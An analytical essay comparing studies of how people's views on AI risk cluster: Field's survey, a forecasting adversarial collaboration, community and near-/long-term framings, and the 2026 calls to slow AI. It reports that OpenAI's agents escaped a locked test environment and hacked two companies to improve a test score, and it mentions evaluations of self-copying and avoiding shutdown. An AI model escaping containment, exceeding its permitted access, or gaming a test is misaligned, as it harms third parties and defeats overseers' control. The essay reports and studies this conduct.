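Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They said when people should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned short texts, and rated the statements again. Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

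Field then calculated which answers went together. People who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving AI. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents closer to the tool view wanted AGI sooner and knew less about AI safety.

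Field clustered statements rather than people, and did not assign respondents to either view or count how many held each. He linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

By his own figures, many respondents mixed the two views. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two answers are consistent, since someone may think that the risk is 1%, that other people exaggerate it, and that 1% is still worth worrying about.

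The correlations would also look much the same if people were spread along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most near the middle. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Field identified "two polarized camps" among AI experts.

The comparisons between professions depend on very few people. Field's percentages by profession cannot come from 111 people, but they exactly fit 86, of whom 57 were academics, 14 worked in industry and eight were safety researchers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers' average agreement that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI was 1.29, compared with 2.93 for the academics. They were only slightly more likely than the academics to expect drives for self-preservation (3.71 against 3.35), although this belief is supposed to be central to the agent view.

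One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which is too low.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the literature. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15%, or about four people, thought that humans could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the worry may come first and lead people to read the literature, and a fellowship in AI safety both attracts worried people and teaches them the vocabulary.

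The randomly assigned texts are a better test of whether learning about the subject changes minds. They shifted views only slightly, and Field could not rule out chance. A few pages may be too short to change anyone's mind.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much more time in April and May 2023, when it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, and two experts on the subject. The concerned group were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

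For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. These were the median answers:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| **Hours spent on the project** | 80 | 31 |
| **Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before** | 0.10% | 25% |
| **The same, after** | 0.12% | 20% |
| **AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100** | 90% | 88% |
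| **Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future** | 2450 | 2045 |
| **Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years** | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptical group's at the start and still about 167 times as high at the end. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

This counts against Field's explanation, at least for these people. The sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The project doesn't show how common either view is, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly.

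The institute also tested whether different expectations about the near future explained the two sides' disagreement, and found that they explained little of it. One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

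Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics put most of the danger after 2100, so the groups differ less about whether AI will do severe harm than about when it will, and how much of that harm will amount to extinction.

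The institute traces part of the remaining gap to different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that this trust in theory might come from the position they had to defend. Anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it has never happened before. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. This reply would be more convincing if those records covered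 forecasts for the end of the century. The institute leaves open how far accuracy about 2030 should count as evidence of accuracy about 2100.

A single percentage may also be a poor way to sort people when they know so little. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides nobody has seen. A person could reasonably say one in six when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, and four in six when asked whether one *could* come up. Two people who know the same things about the die might therefore give very different numbers. Something similar may explain part of the gap over AI, although eight weeks of discussion should have cleared up simple misunderstandings.

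The research appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Most of the short-term questions will have answers in 2030. The institute suggests looking for schools of thought within each group, because people who gave similar numbers had different dangers in mind.

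### A community defined by its practices

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues sort people by what they do together. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which First Monday published in 2024, describes an "epistemic community", meaning people with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to Ahmed and her colleagues, effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk brought several overlapping groups together in this community. They examine four places where it does its work:

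- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions

One paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, decides on a career in reducing risks from AI and ends up building language models at a technology company. The student need not hold any particular view about posthumans or the total amount of happiness. The story also shows how the community's ideas can spread through industry, universities and government as its members take jobs there. Grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund also helped the community grow, and it survived the fund's collapse.

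By this account, both surveys come from the community they study. An AI safety fellowship funded Field's, and the institute's project was an AI forecasting exercise with funding from Open Philanthropy. This means that "familiarity with AI safety concepts" partly measures whether a person has taken part in the community's reading groups and fellowships, though the surveys' figures could still be accurate.

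Practices are easier to observe than beliefs, but shared practices don't establish that people share values. Someone can enter a competition for the prize money or read a forum to criticise it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists in AI safety, found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. Ahmed and her colleagues could answer that people who argue on the same forums in the same vocabulary still share a culture.

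There is good evidence that the AI safety community has its own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk from AI built an intellectual ecosystem separate from academia, leaving behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

The podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes the community more sharply, saying that it is propped up by "its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and that much of its thinking is rooted in American hostility to China. People can make one another more anxious, but the fear is older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 about the dominance of machines, some forty years before the forums existed.

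### Near-term and long-term camps

Ahmed and her colleagues leave out a rival community, usually called AI ethics, whose members study the harms of existing systems. For years people described the two communities as divided between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. The near-term camp worked on privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars, and the long-term camp worked on AGI and superintelligence. Seth Baum called them "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists complained that talk of superintelligence was a distraction, and some futurists answered that superintelligence mattered far more than anything else.

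Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the distinction runs together four separate questions:

1. **Capabilities:** is the concern about today's systems or much more advanced ones?
2. **Impacts:** are the effects immediate, or do they come or last far into the future?
3. **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem?
4. **Extremity:** how large is the harm?

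Each has a range of possible answers, and an issue can be near-term on one and long-term on another. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Here is how that incident compares with three other issues:

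| | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased hiring software** | Current | Immediate | High | Moderate |
| **AI surveillance that permanently changes norms of privacy** | Current | Lasting | Medium | Large |
| **OpenAI's agents hack other companies** | Current | Immediate | High | Small so far |
| **A superintelligence takes control** | Far more advanced | Permanent | Low | Extreme |

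Only the hiring software and the superintelligence fit the old labels neatly. The surveillance case resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which present-day systems do lasting damage. The hacking is a loss of control of the kind the long-term camp had worried about, but it has already happened. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two labels have led researchers to neglect issues that fall between them, including the long-term effects of current systems. They place most of their own work in this area.

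The labels can also make people misread one another. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether research on the problem was important and useful *now*. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, made that objection directly when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

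Sorting people by the four questions is more accurate than sorting them into two camps, but less convenient because it does not produce named schools. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that the questions are related, since the most extreme harms are often the most speculative. If nearly everyone who worried about advanced systems also worried about distant, uncertain and extreme effects, "long-term" would be a reasonable summary of their views.

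*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers more with anticipating what future systems might do. But concerns about transparency, reproducibility, and weak governance appeared in both sets of papers.

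Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to sort the papers into ethics and safety before comparing them, so their study cannot show that there are two fields. They took the ethics papers from two conferences and most of the safety papers from the websites of selected laboratories, institutes and individuals. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue against dividing the field into two camps, and their paper fits the criteria for both groups because they presented it at one of the ethics conferences while Prunkl worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which is on the safety list.

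Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sort people by how they treat the other side. Some try to discredit it, some refuse to discuss the disagreement, and some share a conference with it but divide up the work to avoid arguing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer "critical bridging", where both sides state their differences openly and collaborate on shared problems. They warn that avoiding the discussion helps caricatures persist, such as the belief that everyone in AI safety is a strong longtermist.

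The simplest definition of AI safety would remove the division. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining the field as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Gebru and Buolamwini's test of face-analysis software would then be AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this definition appealing but in tension with how people in the field talk.

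### The calls of 2026 to slow AI

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In September Amodei went further and called for an industry-wide slowdown, while Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that one was unnecessary.

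The July statement was quite cautious, and someone could sign it and still want to build AGI as fast as possible the next month. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In its response, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI wrote that a slower pace might be needed "at some point in the future".

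Cremer and Kemp suggested that techno-utopians seldom support stopping or delaying AI because it is central to the future they want. If so, support for the statement calling for a brake on AI should have come mainly from people with little interest in that future. But Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, lists Ilya Sutskever among the signatories, and Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, aims to build safe superintelligence. The statement also fits badly with the charge of technological determinism, since people who believed that nobody could slow AI would have little reason to ask for a brake.

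The TESCREAL account is harder to test. Torres writes that people in the movement want AGI as quickly as possible, provided that its builders can control it. Agents that break out of a test are a reason to doubt that builders can, so a TESCREAList could consistently ask for more time. Torres also treats doomers and accelerationists as one family that disagrees mainly about timing. Support for a slowdown and opposition to it both fit that view, so neither is evidence for it.

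Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed suggests that longtermists would accept delay. Field's survey suggests that people who think AI will be hard to control would also accept it, whatever they believe about the distant future. Finding out which belief matters more would require asking the signatories.

Commercial interest is the obvious rival explanation for the difference between Amodei and Zuckerberg. A company that is ahead can gain from a general slowdown because it keeps its lead, while a company that is behind has more to lose. This explanation would work if Anthropic had more of a lead to protect. But Anthropic also has old ties to effective altruism, so its doctrine and its commercial interests would lead it to the same position.

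They do so again on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign another open letter, which supported such models. Three days after that letter, Amodei warned about cyberattacks, biological weapons and authoritarian governments, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. If he is right about the dangers, such a crackdown would make the world safer, but it would protect Anthropic's business either way.

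Critics also cannot reliably infer what a company's leaders believe or want from how fast it builds AI, because the companies face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two labs each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and that a lab racing alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. So a company that builds as fast as it can may sincerely want everyone to slow down.

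The employees' positions are more informative than the chief executives'. Some signatories worked at Meta but took a different line from Zuckerberg, which their employer's commercial position cannot explain. Signing was presumably easier at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed. Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* opens with an earlier report for the US State Department, in which many people working in AI had already expressed concern about its safety.

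Comparing signatories with colleagues at the same company who did not sign would separate the two explanations better. If commercial position matters most, the share of employees who signed should vary mainly from company to company. If beliefs matter most, signatories should hold different beliefs from colleagues who did not sign. Field's nine statements, with a few questions about transhumanism and future generations, would be a good start for a questionnaire.

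Neither doctrine nor market position easily explains Sam Altman's change of tone. Axios describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration, but after the hacking he said that OpenAI had been forced to pause its own model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. He probably had not adopted a new moral philosophy that month. The incident may have changed his company's interests, since customers and regulators were now watching, but it also demonstrated dangerous behaviour in practice. The sceptics in the forecasting project had found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said that evidence of this kind would change their minds.
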